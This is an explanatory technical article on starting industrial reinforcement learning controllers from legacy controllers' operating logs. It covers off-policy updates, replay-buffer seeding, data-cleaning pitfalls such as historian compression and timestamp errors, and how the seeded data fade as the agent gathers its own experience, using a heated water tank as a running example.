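# Starting industrial reinforcement learning from a legacy controller's logs: methods, data gaps and safety on live plant

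## What does it mean to start a learning controller from a plant's old logs?

Most industrial equipment, including boilers, chillers and distillation columns, runs under automatic controllers, and many plants keep time-stamped records of what those controllers measured and did. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to control a system by acting on it and receiving a score, called the reward, for the results. An agent without experience acts more or less at random, which is harmless in a computer game but wastes fuel and may damage equipment in a boiler house. Starting from old logs means first training the agent on the plant's existing records, before it controls any equipment.

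The *legacy controller* is the device, program or person that ran the plant before the agent and produced the records. The *operating log* is the record of measurements, setpoints and commands. A *warm start* is any use of earlier data that lets the agent start out performing better than it would by acting randomly.

### The controllers that leave the logs

A control loop consists of a sensor, a controller and an actuator, such as a valve, a pump or a heating element. The controller compares the sensor's reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and sends the actuator a command based on the difference, called the error. The plant responds, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats.

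The crudest controller in wide use is the relay, which has two outputs, on and off. A relay with a single threshold would switch back and forth at every flicker of the sensor, so engineers give it two, with a gap between them in which it keeps its last position. Many household thermostats work this way. Rule-based controllers string together conditions of the if-then kind. *Improving Q-Learning for Real-World Control* (2025) contains a very plain one for a hybrid tractor: run on the engine when the required power is above 110 kW, and on the battery otherwise. The PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) sets its output continuously, from three terms:

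u(t) = K · ( e(t) + (1/Tᵢ) ∫ e dt + T_d · de/dt )

Here e is the error, and K, Tᵢ and T_d are parameters an engineer tunes. The proportional term is proportional to the present error. The integral term adds up past error, which removes the steady offset that proportional action alone tends to leave. The derivative term depends on how fast the error is changing, which lets the controller anticipate to some extent. According to *PID Controllers, 2nd Edition*, all industries use PID controllers in large numbers, and they suffice for many problems where the process is benign and the demands are modest. They become difficult to tune on plants that are complex or change with time (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*).

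None of these controllers learns in its ordinary form. A relay that has run a tank for ten years still switches at the same thresholds as on its first day, and its switching doesn't depend on the price of electricity unless someone builds that in. Replacing it may well bring some benefit, and ten years of its records are already stored on a server.

### A heated tank

In a simple example, a relay switches a hot-water tank's heater on when the water falls below 58 °C and off when it rises above 62 °C. Once a minute, a data system logs the temperature and whether the heater is on. The tank holds 200 litres and has a 2.36 kW heater, like the one on which Ruelens, Claessens and colleagues (2015) tested a learning agent in the laboratory in *Reinforcement Learning Applied to an Electric Water Heater*. At that power, the heater warms a well-mixed tank by about 0.17 °C a minute. If hot-water use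 and losses through the walls take back 0.05 °C a minute, the temperature rises by 0.12 °C a minute with the heater on and falls by 0.05 °C a minute with it off. The logged temperature therefore follows a sawtooth, rising for just over half an hour and falling for about eighty minutes, twelve or thirteen times a day.

Reinforcement learning takes such a record in units called transitions. A transition holds a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. The state describes the plant at the moment of decision, and for the tank it is the temperature together with the heater's position in the minute just past. (The position belongs there because between 58 and 62 °C the temperature alone does not settle what the relay will do.) The action is the heater command for the coming minute. The log contains no rewards, so an engineer has to write a formula for them, for instance

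r = −|T′ − 60| − 0.5a

where T′ is the next temperature and a is 1 for on and 0 for off. The agent loses one point for each degree away from 60 °C and half a point for each minute of heating. Two minutes from one morning then look like this:

| Time | State s | Action a | Reward r | Next state s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 60.50 °C, heater on | on | −0.62 − 0.50 = −1.12 | 60.62 °C, heater on |
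| 09:13 | 62.06 °C, heater on | off | −2.01 | 62.01 °C, heater off |

At 09:00 the water is warming and the relay leaves the heater on. By 09:13 the temperature has passed 62 °C and the relay switches the heater off. A full day of logging yields 1,440 such transitions.

### Policies and values

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each possible action. The relay is also a policy, called the *behaviour policy* because it chose the actions in the data. The agent searches for a policy that maximises total reward over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a reward 100 minutes ahead counts for a bit over a third as much as an immediate one, so the rewards that matter most fall within roughly one sawtooth cycle.

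The central quantity is the Q-function, also called the critic. It gives the expected total of discounted rewards for taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on:

Q(s, a) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … )

With a good Q-function, a controller can run the tank by comparing Q for "on" with Q for "off" and choosing the higher. (Process engineers often use costs instead of rewards, as Bloor and colleagues do, and choose the lowest.) Q is based on a sum of future rewards that never ends, so an agent can't wait to observe all of it. The Bellman equation splits the sum into the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the state the plant reaches next. This lets an agent learn something from a single transition.

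### One update from another controller's data

The update starts by computing a target for the value of the logged state and action:

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the log. The next action a′ does not. It is the action that the agent's own current policy would take in s′. The agent then moves its old estimate a small step, of size η, towards the target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · ( y − Q(s, a) )

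For the 09:00 transition, suppose the agent's current estimates at 60.62 °C are −40 for switching off and −42 for staying on. Its policy would switch off, so y = −1.12 + 0.99 × (−40) = −40.72. If the old estimate for heating at 60.50 °C was −45 and η is 0.1, the new estimate is −45 + 0.1 × 4.28, or about −44.57.

The relay kept the heater on at 60.62 °C, but the calculation doesn't use the relay's choice. This makes the update *off-policy*, meaning that the agent learns the value of one way of acting from data that another way of acting produced. The on-policy method SARSA would use the action that actually followed, "on", and get a target of −42.70. If SARSA learned from this log, its estimates would gradually move towards the value of continuing to act as the relay does.

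Swapping the next action like that is legitimate because the plant's response recorded in a transition depends on the state and the action, not on what chose the action. A minute of heating at 2.36 kW warms the water by the same amount whether a relay, an operator or a neural network ordered it. The legacy controller only determines which pairs of state and action appear in the log, and how often. The update concerns one such pair at a time, so it does not depend on why the relay chose that action. Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, rely on this property when they feed human demonstrations to an off-policy algorithm, and Bloor and colleagues list historical process data among the material that off-policy methods can use.

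The argument depends on the Markov assumption, that the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If someone opens a drain valve and the log doesn't record it, the same state and action lead to a different result, and the agent cannot tell why. The argument also applies only to targets that extend a single step ahead. Some methods add up, say, ten logged rewards before using the Q-function, because this spreads information about a rare reward through the estimates faster. Nine of those ten actions come after the one being evaluated, and the relay chose them all, so the estimate shifts back towards the relay's own value. Vecerik and colleagues use such sums, but they define them for a policy close to the agent's current one.

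The example has a further weakness. The figure of −40 is for switching off at 60.62 °C on the way up, which the relay never did, so no logged data support it, but the formula can still be calculated with it. Q-learning, the basic off-policy method, has been proven to converge to the best achievable values, but Bloor and colleagues note that the proof requires sufficient exploration, and a relay with fixed thresholds does not explore.

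### The replay buffer and soft actor-critic

Off-policy agents keep their transitions in a replay buffer. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes the usual form as a fixed-capacity store in which new transitions overwrite the oldest, and the agent draws small random batches for its updates. The agent can use each transition many times. Random drawing also breaks up the sequence, which matters because consecutive minutes in a tank are nearly identical and a neural network learns badly from a long run of near-copies. The tractor agent in *Improving Q-Learning for Real-World Control* had room for 200,000 transitions and drew 64 at a time. A buffer of that size would hold about 139 days of the tank's log.

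*Hypersonic Flow Control* (2026), which applies off-policy learning to the air intakes of hypersonic engines, warns that a very large buffer may keep experience from policies so old that it no longer reflects what the current policy does. A legacy controller's log has this problem from the start, because the data came from a different controller.

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is a common choice of algorithm for this work. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced it, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) refined it. SAC trains a policy network, the actor, alongside the critic, and it works with continuous actions, such as a heater power anywhere between zero and full. The actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. Its objective is reward plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness of that distribution, so it keeps trying alternatives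 when several actions look about equally good. The target becomes y = r + γ( min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π(a′|s′) ), with both Q-values taken at s′ and at an action a′ drawn from the actor. The agent trains two critics and uses the lower value, because a single critic tends to overestimate and the actor then learns to favour the overestimated actions. Slowly updated copies of the critics supply the values in the target, which steadies the learning. The temperature α sets the weight of the entropy bonus, and the refined version adjusts it automatically to hold the average entropy near a chosen level. The published algorithm starts with an empty replay buffer, but Haarnoja and colleagues state that critics and actor can both train entirely on off-policy data, so the mathematics allows an engineer to fill the buffer beforehand.

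### Three uses for a log

Filling the buffer beforehand is called *seeding*. The agent then acts and learns as usual, except that its first batches come from the legacy controller's transitions. The tractor study seeded about a quarter of its buffer, in one trial with a mixture of the 110 kW rule and an optimised schedule. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) treats a similar method as standard practice in off-policy learning, where the initial policy runs unchanged for a while and the agent learns from the accumulated data.

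In *offline training*, the agent learns a complete policy from the fixed log before it acts. It then improves that policy with data from its own operation, a stage known as fine-tuning.

Engineers can also use the log to build a *simulator* by fitting a model of the plant to the records. The agent then practises on the model, where its mistakes can't harm the real plant. Bloor and colleagues describe a bioprocess case in which a policy trained at length on an approximate model and then adapted online to the true dynamics. How well this works depends on the plant. A stirred tank is easy to model, whereas *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists the cooling plant of a data centre among the systems too complex to model properly.

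A team can combine these uses, for example by training offline on a log, rehearsing on a simulator, and then seeding the buffer with the same log.

### The price of starting from nothing

One major reason to start from old logs is that industrial plants are slow. A plant sampled every five minutes yields 288 transitions a day. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to teach a small four-legged robot to walk, without simulation or earlier data, in 160,000 steps, which took about two hours. At 288 steps a day, that would take 555 days. They also taught a three-fingered hand to turn a valve from camera images in 300,000 steps, which took 20 hours and would take nearly three years at the plant's pace. These figures show why a method considered sample-efficient in robotics can be impractical on a plant, but they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because temperature control is a different task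 from walking and a single heating loop may need far fewer steps.

A plant log with five years of records at five-minute intervals contains about 525,000 transitions, more than either robot used. This comparison overstates the log's value, however, because the robots' steps came from their own varied attempts, while the plant's may be the same cycle repeated thousands of times.

Trial and error can also harm the equipment. The robot could lose its balance under an untrained policy, and Haarnoja and colleagues note that too many falls would eventually damage it. More generally, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a real system has no separate copy for training, so every exploratory action happens on the working equipment, and the agent must behave acceptably throughout learning.

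In an experiment by Ruelens and colleagues, an agent learned from scratch to switch a water heater on and off so as to minimise the electricity bill under varying prices. It explored for ten days, at first choosing between on and off with equal probability. Over 40 days it cut the cost by 15% compared with the ordinary thermostat, or by 28% if the ten exploration days are left out. Part of that saving came from the next day's prices, which the agent received and the thermostat did not use. The gap between the two percentages is still a fair measure of how much money is lost by starting without experience. Exploration was relatively low-risk here, because a backup controller overruled the agent whenever the stored heat left its permitted range. Random switching could therefore waste money but could not leave the household without hot water. The experiment did not use the thermostat's logs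 for a warm start. It is unclear whether they would have saved most of the ten exploration days, since the logs of a thermostat that ignores prices contain few examples of waiting for a cheap hour.

### Where the idea comes from

The techniques behind this approach are decades old. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* traces the replay buffer to work by Lin in 1992. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), the paper that did most to set out the modern version of the approach, reports that Schaal was pre-training agents on demonstrations by 1996 but found that it helped on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart.

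Seeding a learner from a rule-based controller has a close precedent in dialogue systems. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2016) trained a program to book cinema tickets through conversation and found that an agent exploring at random never completed a booking in thousands of conversations. So they wrote a simple rule-based agent, which succeeded 18.3% of the time, and put 100 of its conversations into the learner's replay buffer before training. Their agents learned the task only with this step, which they called replay buffer spiking. It worked even though the rule-based agent usually failed, because some of its conversations reached the reward.

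Hester and colleagues argued that accurate simulators are rare, but most real systems have data from a previous controller, human or machine, that performs reasonably well. Their method, DQfD, trains on such data first and keeps it permanently in the replay buffer while the agent adds its own. They tested it on Atari games, using demonstrations from human players. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a comparable learner without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games. Vecerik and colleagues' method, DDPGfD, extended the idea to continuous actions and a real robot arm. People guided an arm by hand through 100 short demonstrations of inserting a part into a socket, and the recorded transitions went into the buffer before training began and stayed there.

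Operating logs differ from demonstrations, however. Someone who guides a robot arm is showing it how to complete a task that has a clear end. A relay's log is a by-product of routine operation, and keeping a tank near 60 °C is a continuous task with no point of completion. Results from demonstrations therefore apply to plant logs only to the extent that the logs contain something worth learning from.

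In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning on real systems, the first of which is training offline from the fixed logs of an existing controller. They describe this as the usual situation, since in many cases the agent replaces an earlier control system whose logs are available. In their scheme, the legacy controller's data are used to train an initial policy π₀, π₀ then runs the system and produces new data for training π₁, and so on. Each round can also include data collected earlier. The paper is a research agenda and reports no plant trial, but it proposes measuring *warm-start performance*, the total reward π₀ earns when trained only on the old controller's data. They recommend this measure because system owners usually set a minimum standard, and π₀'s performance often determines whether they let the agent run the equipment at all.

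## How are operating logs turned into data an agent can learn from?

Training a first policy on the old controller's data requires transitions, which no plant records. Plants instead have a historian, a database that keeps every sensor reading and command as a separate series, each recorded at its own rate and often thinned to save space. An engineer has to decide how long one step lasts, which reading belongs with which command, what reward to assign each row and which periods to discard. A mistake in any of these decisions, most of which look clerical, produces rows that are correctly formatted but physically false, and the learning algorithm uses them like any others.

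### Choosing the control interval

The tank's log has one row a minute. At one row a second, heating would raise the temperature by only 0.002 °C per step, which would be lost in rounding and sensor noise. At one row an hour, the relay could heat for half an hour and switch off within a single step, so neither "on" nor "off" would describe what happened. The discount factor, γ, also has to change with the interval. A γ of 0.99 per minute corresponds to about 0.95 per five minutes, so an engineer who lengthens the step to five minutes but leaves γ at 0.99 makes the agent plan five times further ahead than intended.

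A five-minute time step is common in buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used it at two chiller plants but found that no single interval suited every action. A change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but the chillers were not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. They used hand-written rules instead of the learned model to set the number of running chillers. Combustion calls for shorter steps. In *A Data-driven Multi-Step Temporal Difference Pretraining Framework of Deep Q-Network*, Pu, Wu and colleagues worked with boiler data sampled every second and control instructions issued every 20 seconds. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) resampled all their data for coal-fired power units to steps of 20 to 30 seconds, depending on the quality of the sensor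 data.

### Matching readings to commands

The time series need synchronized timestamps before an engineer can combine them into transitions. Suppose the historian stamps the tank's heater commands one minute late. The relay switched off at 09:13, but the 09:13 row shows "62.06 °C, on", and the next temperature is 62.01 °C. Only about 25 of the day's 1,440 rows are wrong, two per cycle. But a correct log has no rows with the heater on above 62 °C, while this one has a dozen a day, and the water cools in all of them.

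Filling the gaps between stored values causes similar trouble. If the historian stored "on" at 08:40 and "off" at 09:13, a straight line between them shows the heater fading to half power around 08:56, when it actually stayed on until 09:13. Commands should keep their last value until the next change. Interpolating temperatures causes a less obvious problem, because the value for 09:05 then depends partly on a reading taken at 09:13, which a live agent could not have. Luo and colleagues filled small gaps in their live data by looking back over a set period, so they used only past measurements.

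### Compressed records

Many historians discard readings that lie close to a straight line, usually by swinging-door compression, which Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) describe in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*. Two lines, called doors, are hinged a fixed distance above and below the last archived reading. With each new reading, the upper door swings up as far as it must to keep all readings beneath it, and the lower door swings down as far as it must to keep them all above it. Once the doors open past parallel, the historian archives the previous reading and starts again from there. The readings in between are lost, and anyone who later requests the data gets straight lines between the archived points.

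In the tank example, the distance is 0.08 °C, or 2% of the signal's range. *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025) describes this setting as a common default. The example starts just after the historian has archived the 09:11 reading. The slopes are in °C per minute.

| Time | Measured | Upper door's slope | Lower door's slope | Reconstructed |
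|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:11 | 61.82 °C | – | – | 61.82 °C |
| 09:12 | 61.94 °C | 0.04 | 0.20 | 61.88 °C |
| 09:13 | 62.06 °C | 0.08 | 0.16 | 61.95 °C |
| 09:14 | 62.01 °C | 0.08 | 0.09 | 62.01 °C |
| 09:15 | 61.96 °C | 0.08 | 0.055 | set by the next archived point |

At 09:15 the upper door is steeper than the lower one, so the historian archives the 09:14 reading. The peak at 09:13 is gone. If the heater's switching times survive intact, the relay now appears to switch off at 61.95 °C, below its threshold, and the water then warms by 0.06 °C with the heater off. (On a long, clean ramp the doors would have been almost parallel by the time of the turn, and the historian would have caught the peak. The damage comes when a new segment has started shortly before.)

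Thornhill and colleagues tested data compression on three flow signals from BP plants. Compression shifted the mean and shrank the variance. When the compression factor, the ratio of original to archived data, exceeded 3, two linear signals tested as non-linear. The researchers proposed that data with a factor of 3 or less could be used with caution. In 21 data series from Celanese Canada, they estimated factors of up to 93.8, and only five series met this limit. They did not train a learning agent, so the limit is a borrowed rule of thumb for reinforcement learning.

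Faqehi and colleagues are less concerned about compressing slow signals. They reduced a temperature series from 1,000 points to 32, a factor of about 31, and judged the loss minimal. The loss may be minimal for a trend chart, but an agent learns from the differences between neighbouring rows, and compression replaces those with straight lines. In their forecasting tests on the compressed temperature data, the average error of a linear regression fell from 0.20 to 0.04, while that of ARMA, a standard time-series model, rose from 0.23 to 0.70. They suggest that compression may have filtered out noise. Straight lines are also easy to predict, so a low prediction error on compressed data is weak evidence that a model has learned how the plant behaves.

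### Which action to record

A command can change on its way to the equipment, so each action can have up to three versions: what the controller ordered, what the intermediate layers passed on, and what the equipment measurably did. In Luo and colleagues' plants, the building management system ran safety checks and could alter an action before passing it on. The tank might have a thermal cut-out that overrules the relay. If the log holds only the relay's command, it will show "on" for minutes when the cut-out had stopped the heating and the water was cooling.

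Deliberate smoothing has the same effect. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, sent their cooling units the average of the policy's latest output and the four before it. If the policy outputs a fan speed of 40% four times and then 60%, the fan receives a command of 44%. Anyone who later trains on these records with 60% as the action will attribute the cooling power and electricity use at 44% to a fan speed of 60%.

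Which version of the action to use depends on what the agent will control. If its orders will pass through the same cut-outs and safety checks, those layers are part of the plant, and the ordered action is a reasonable choice, provided that the state shows when a layer is intervening. If the new installation will bypass or replace them, the agent needs the applied action. The measured action, such as the heater's current, is the best evidence of what was applied, though it includes sensor noise and sometimes a delay. It is worth checking which version a dataset contains. For example, *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024), which published records from 11 buildings, defines its actions as the setpoints the agent requests.

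### Rebuilding the reward

The plant historian usually records the variables needed to calculate the reward. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy consumed in each five-minute step. Pu and colleagues combined terms for steam flow, oxygen in the flue gas and drum pressure. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) points out that an engineer can score recorded operation with any reward function, so the formula can be changed later without collecting new data.

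Errors in the reward tend to come from meters and units. The tank's heater uses about 0.04 kWh a minute. If the electricity meter counts in steps of 0.1 kWh, about three in five heating minutes appear to cost nothing and the rest appear to cost far too much. Calculating energy use from the heater's rated power avoids this. The shape of the reward formula also matters. In Pu and colleagues' comparison, an agent trained on a reward that fell linearly with deviation from the target reacted to small deviations. It adjusted the coal feed and air supply more often than an agent trained on a bell-shaped reward, which is nearly flat around the target. Frequent adjustments may wear out the actuators.

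For the data centre, Zhan and colleagues weighted each reward term by the reciprocal of its average over the dataset, which brings all terms to a similar scale. Idle periods left in the data would change these averages and so shift the weights.

### Shutdowns and mode changes

No transition should span a stop. If technicians drain the tank for maintenance and the engineer deletes the gap, the last row before it and the first row after it become consecutive. The log then contains a false transition in which the water drops from 60 °C to 18 °C during one minute of heating.

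A less obvious error is to mark every cut in the log as the end of an episode. Reinforcement learning software usually has a flag for this, which removes the estimated future value from the training target and leaves only the immediate reward, r. The tank's Q-values lie near −40, but a flagged row gets a target near −1. States that happened to precede maintenance then look far better than neighbouring states, and the policy drifts towards them. For a planned stop, the engineer should end the sequence without the flag and keep the estimated future value of the last valid state. If the control actions caused a trip, the episode did end there, so the row should carry the flag and a penalty.

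Logged data needs operating mode labels. Some chiller plants can switch to free cooling, which uses cold outside air instead of the compressors. The historian may still record a chiller setpoint then, even though it has no effect, and without a mode label the agent would underestimate how much the setpoint matters. Data from transitional periods may also be misleading. When Luo and colleagues compared their agent with the legacy controller on alternate days, they excluded the two hours after each handover because the previous controller's effects lingered. Logged transitions from such hours are still valid if the state captures those effects, but often it does not.

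### Delays and missing state

Too many state variables make learning harder when data are scarce, but with too few, identical rows in the log lead to different results. Luo and colleagues kept 50 of 176 available measurements. At the coal plants, Zhan and colleagues started with more than 800 sensors and merged those that monitored similar conditions, which left 100 to 170 state variables.

The tank's latched relay position is a small example of the second problem. Suppose the new agent will adjust the relay's setpoint instead of switching the heater itself, as is common in buildings. The logged setpoint is always 60 °C. After a reading of 60.50 °C, the next is 60.62 °C if the relay is latched on and the water is warming, or 60.45 °C if the relay is latched off and the water is cooling. A model given only temperature and setpoint can't distinguish these cases, so it can at best predict the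 average change. The water spends about 33 minutes of each cycle rising by 0.12 °C a minute and 80 minutes falling by 0.05 °C a minute, which averages out to zero, so the model would predict that the temperature never changes between the two thresholds.

A missing relay position does less harm if the agent commands the heater directly, because the transition then includes whether the heater was on or off, which determines the next temperature. The position still matters for any method that predicts the relay's next action. If it wasn't logged, an engineer can usually infer it from the last threshold the temperature crossed, unless data compression has smoothed out the crossing.

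Delays hide state in a similar way. If the tank's sensor responds three minutes late, the measured temperature keeps rising for three minutes after every switch-off, so in the logged rows, switching off appears to warm the water. The state is missing the heat that has yet to reach the sensor. Adding the last few commands and readings supplies most of that information, and a recurrent neural network does this automatically by carrying a memory from step to step. Both Pu and colleagues and the coal-plant team used such networks.

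Pu and colleagues also added up several logged rewards before applying the Q-function. With one-step targets, their agent often cut the coal feed when steam was already short. With three steps, 83.4% of its actions made physical and operational sense, but performance declined again with five. They attribute the decline to growing approximation error. Longer sums also pull the agent towards the legacy controller's behaviour, which may have contributed. They tested the agent on historical data from one boiler, without a live trial, so the best number of steps could well differ elsewhere.

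The historian does not record some variables. The coal plants had no sensor for the coal's chemical properties, so operators typed them in. Kubosawa and colleagues estimated the purity of the feed to a methanol distillation column by adjusting a simulator until its temperatures and flows matched the plant's. After an unsteady start, the error was generally below 2%, and the estimate took about five minutes to follow a sudden change. This method cannot distinguish a steam meter that reads too high from a column that loses more heat to the air, because both produce the same heat balance.

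### Records of a plant that has changed

If someone replaces the tank's 2.36 kW heater with a 3 kW one, a minute of heating raises the temperature by about 0.165 °C instead of 0.12 °C. The old rows were correct when the historian stored them, but they no longer describe how the tank behaves. A model fitted to five years of old rows and one month of new ones would still predict roughly 0.12 °C, because the age of the equipment is, in effect, another state variable missing from the data.

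Changes may be gradual or sudden. Luo and colleagues report that mineral deposits, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and that cleaning restores it at once. Technicians also recalibrate sensors, as they did with drifting thermometers in the same trials. If the tank's thermometer had been reading 1 °C low, the log would show a rise of 1.12 °C for a minute of heating that spans the recalibration, 1 °C of which comes from the correction. Every earlier reading of "60 °C" would mean the water was at 61 °C. Adding the offset to the old readings fixes this if someone recorded the date and size of the correction.

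An edit to the control code can invalidate old transitions, depending on what changed and how the agent's action is defined. Suppose an engineer lowers the relay's thresholds by one degree. If the agent's action is the heater command, the old transitions remain valid because only the behaviour policy has changed. If the action is the relay's setpoint, the edit changes how the plant responds to that action, so the old transitions no longer describe the current plant. Luo and colleagues faced the second problem during their live experiment, when the code that converted the agent's actions into raw equipment commands changed several times.

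The simplest way to handle changes in a plant is to drop old data. At the coal plants, Zhan and colleagues used only the latest one to two years of logs because equipment had changed and deteriorated, and they designed the system to be retrained every few months. But if less than a year of data remains, it won't cover a full cycle of seasons. If the date of a change is known, engineers can keep the older data and label the two periods "before" and "after", so that the agent can still learn from what they have in common.

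### What published projects started with

| Project | Plant | Records | Interval | Prepared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | chiller plants | under a year from the legacy controller | 5 min | 50 state variables, 12 actions |
| Zhan and colleagues | coal-fired power units | 1–2 years | 20–30 s | 1–2 million records, 30–50 actions |
| Zhan and colleagues | data centre, room A | 20 months | 5 min | about 180,000 samples, 108 features |
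| Zhan and colleagues | data centre, room B | 15 months | 5 min | about 140,000 samples, 101 features |
| Zhan and colleagues | data-centre testbed | 61 days | 2 min | about 43,000 samples, 105 features |
| Kubosawa and colleagues | methanol column | 25 days, plus 50 simulated | 5 min | training data for the purity estimate |

The row counts are modest. The data-centre team notes that standard offline benchmarks often provide a million samples for much simpler tasks.

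### Checks before training

Some checks need only the table of rows. For example, the number of rows should match the length of the record divided by the interval. Luo and colleagues found missing data, physically implausible values, sudden jumps, stuck sensors and readings whose units differed from those in the constraints. They made a checklist of these faults, which made the second site much quicker to prepare.

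Thornhill and colleagues give a test for compression. On a straight line, the second difference, yᵢ₊₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, is zero, so counting zeros shows how much of a series is interpolated. If n of N values give zero, the compression factor is roughly N/(N − n). The test needs a small tolerance for rounding. It underestimates the factor if someone exported the data at a longer interval than the historian used, and non-zero values appearing in pairs are a sign of this. A setpoint that never moves will also look compressed, but this does no harm.

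Other checks use what engineers know about the plant. On the tank, the water should warm in rows where the heater is on. If it doesn't, shifting the command series a few rows either way to find the best match with the temperature changes will expose a wrong timestamp or a delay. Among rows with nearly the same state and action, outcomes that fall into two clusters suggest a missing variable or a change of equipment. Fitting a simple model to the first year of data and testing it on each later month will show when the plant began to change.

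If the legacy controller's rules are known, the engineer can also run them on the logged temperatures and compare the results with the logged commands. For the tank's relay, the two should match almost perfectly. Clusters of mismatches may come from log compression, shifted clocks, edited thresholds or unrecorded manual control, and their dates usually help identify the cause.

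## How does the old controller's data shape the agent's early behaviour?

Once the log is a clean table of transitions, an engineer can load it into the replay buffer and start the agent. The legacy controller then influences the agent only through the logged transitions that the agent samples for its updates. The strength of that influence depends on what the logged transitions contain and what share of the samples they make up.

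### The first hours

A seeded agent does not begin by behaving like the old controller. An update moves the estimated value of a logged action towards its target, but it doesn't reward the agent for choosing that action. If the tank's relay heated at 59 °C ten thousand times, the agent gets a well-founded estimate of the value of heating at that temperature, but the repetition itself doesn't make it favour heating. The DQfD method of Hester and colleagues adds a term that favours the demonstrator's choice, which plain seeding lacks.

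The agent's first actions can be random even if its buffer is full of the old controller's data. In the usual training loop, the agent acts and stores the result before it updates its networks, which start with random weights. On a real plant, an engineer would want to run thousands of updates on the log before the agent acts, which amounts to brief offline training.

The old controller's data dominate the first rounds of training. In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues (2025) trained agents to run the heating and ventilation of a simulated office building. They seeded the replay buffer with 6,720 transitions from the building's fixed schedule. In each round, the agent collected 50 new transitions and made 200 updates, each using 256 transitions from the buffer. The first round therefore drew 51,200 samples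 from a buffer in which over 99% of the transitions came from the schedule. At that stage, the critic can be accurate only around the temperatures and hours that the schedule covered, and the agent's policy is whichever one that critic rates highest.

On the tank, the agent has to guess the value of choices the relay never made, such as switching off early. Errors in these guesses can make it depart from the relay's behaviour for no good reason.

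### How quickly the old data fade

Under uniform sampling, every row in the buffer has the same chance of selection. If an engineer seeds N rows and the agent has since added n of its own, the old controller's share of the draws is

N / (N + n)

A plant running at five-minute steps adds 288 rows a day. The table compares a seed of 1,440 rows, or five days of operation, with a full year's log of 105,120 rows.

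| Agent's own experience | Old data's share, 1,440 rows seeded | Old data's share, 105,120 rows seeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 83% | 99.7% |
| 5 days | 50% | 98.6% |
| 30 days | 14% | 92% |
| 45 days | 10% | 89% |
| 1 year | 1.4% | 50% |

The old controller's share of the data falls to half once the agent has gathered as many rows as the engineer seeded, and to a tenth once it has gathered nine times as many. Reaching a tenth takes 45 days with the small seed and nine years with the large one.

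A high share of old data delays corrections, even though a row from the old controller is as valid for an off-policy update as one of the agent's own. Suppose the agent starts with the year's log and makes a serious mistake on its first day. With batches of 256 rows, the row that records the mistake is sampled about once in 412 batches. An agent that makes one update per five-minute step would train on it about once every day and a half, and could repeat the mistake in the meantime. Twenty updates per step would shorten that interval to under two hours.

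The size of the buffer limits how much of the old data the agent keeps and for how long. A buffer with room for 200,000 rows begins to overwrite the year's log after 329 days and drops the last of it after 694. One with room for 50,000 can hold only the latest 174 days of the log, and after a month of operation old data makes up 83% of its rows, compared with 92% in the larger buffer. A small buffer is thus a crude way to phase out old data sooner, but it loses whole seasons.

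Repetition in the log gives the old controller extra weight. Goldfeder, Trigo and colleagues describe their 6,720 seeded transitions as seven days' worth, but at their 15-minute steps seven days is only 672. *Scripts*, a documentation page for the simulator, gives ten runs of 672 steps as the default for filling a buffer. If they used that setting, the buffer held the same week ten times, with the same weather and schedule each time. The copies would add little information but give the old controller ten times the weight. A relay's log is repetitive in the same way because it records the same sawtooth pattern over and over. Thinning out the repeats before seeding would probably take little effort and would let the agent's own experience count sooner.

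### Two buffers, half and half

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, proposed a method that removes the dependence on the size of the log. They call it RLPD, for reinforcement learning with prior data, and base it on soft actor-critic. It works as follows:

1. Load the log into one buffer, which never changes, and open a second, empty buffer for the agent's own transitions.
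2. Give one actor and a group of critics, ten by default, random starting weights.
3. Let the agent act for one step and store the result in the second buffer.
4. Draw half a batch from each buffer. Calculate the target y = r + γ min Qᵢ(s′, a′), where the minimum runs over one or two critics picked at random, and move all the critics towards it. Repeat this step several times.
5. Adjust the actor towards actions that score well on the average of all the critics, and return to step 3.

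The agent gets no offline training beforehand, and nothing constrains it to the old controller's actions. The repeated updates in step 4 spread information through the old data faster but also make the critics overfit, which the large group of critics counteracts. The entropy bonus in the target is optional, and Ball and colleagues suggest leaving it out at first.

With the half-and-half rule, the agent learns sooner from its own actions. In the earlier example, the row with the first day's mistake would appear in nearly half of all batches, because 128 of every 256 draws come from only 288 rows.

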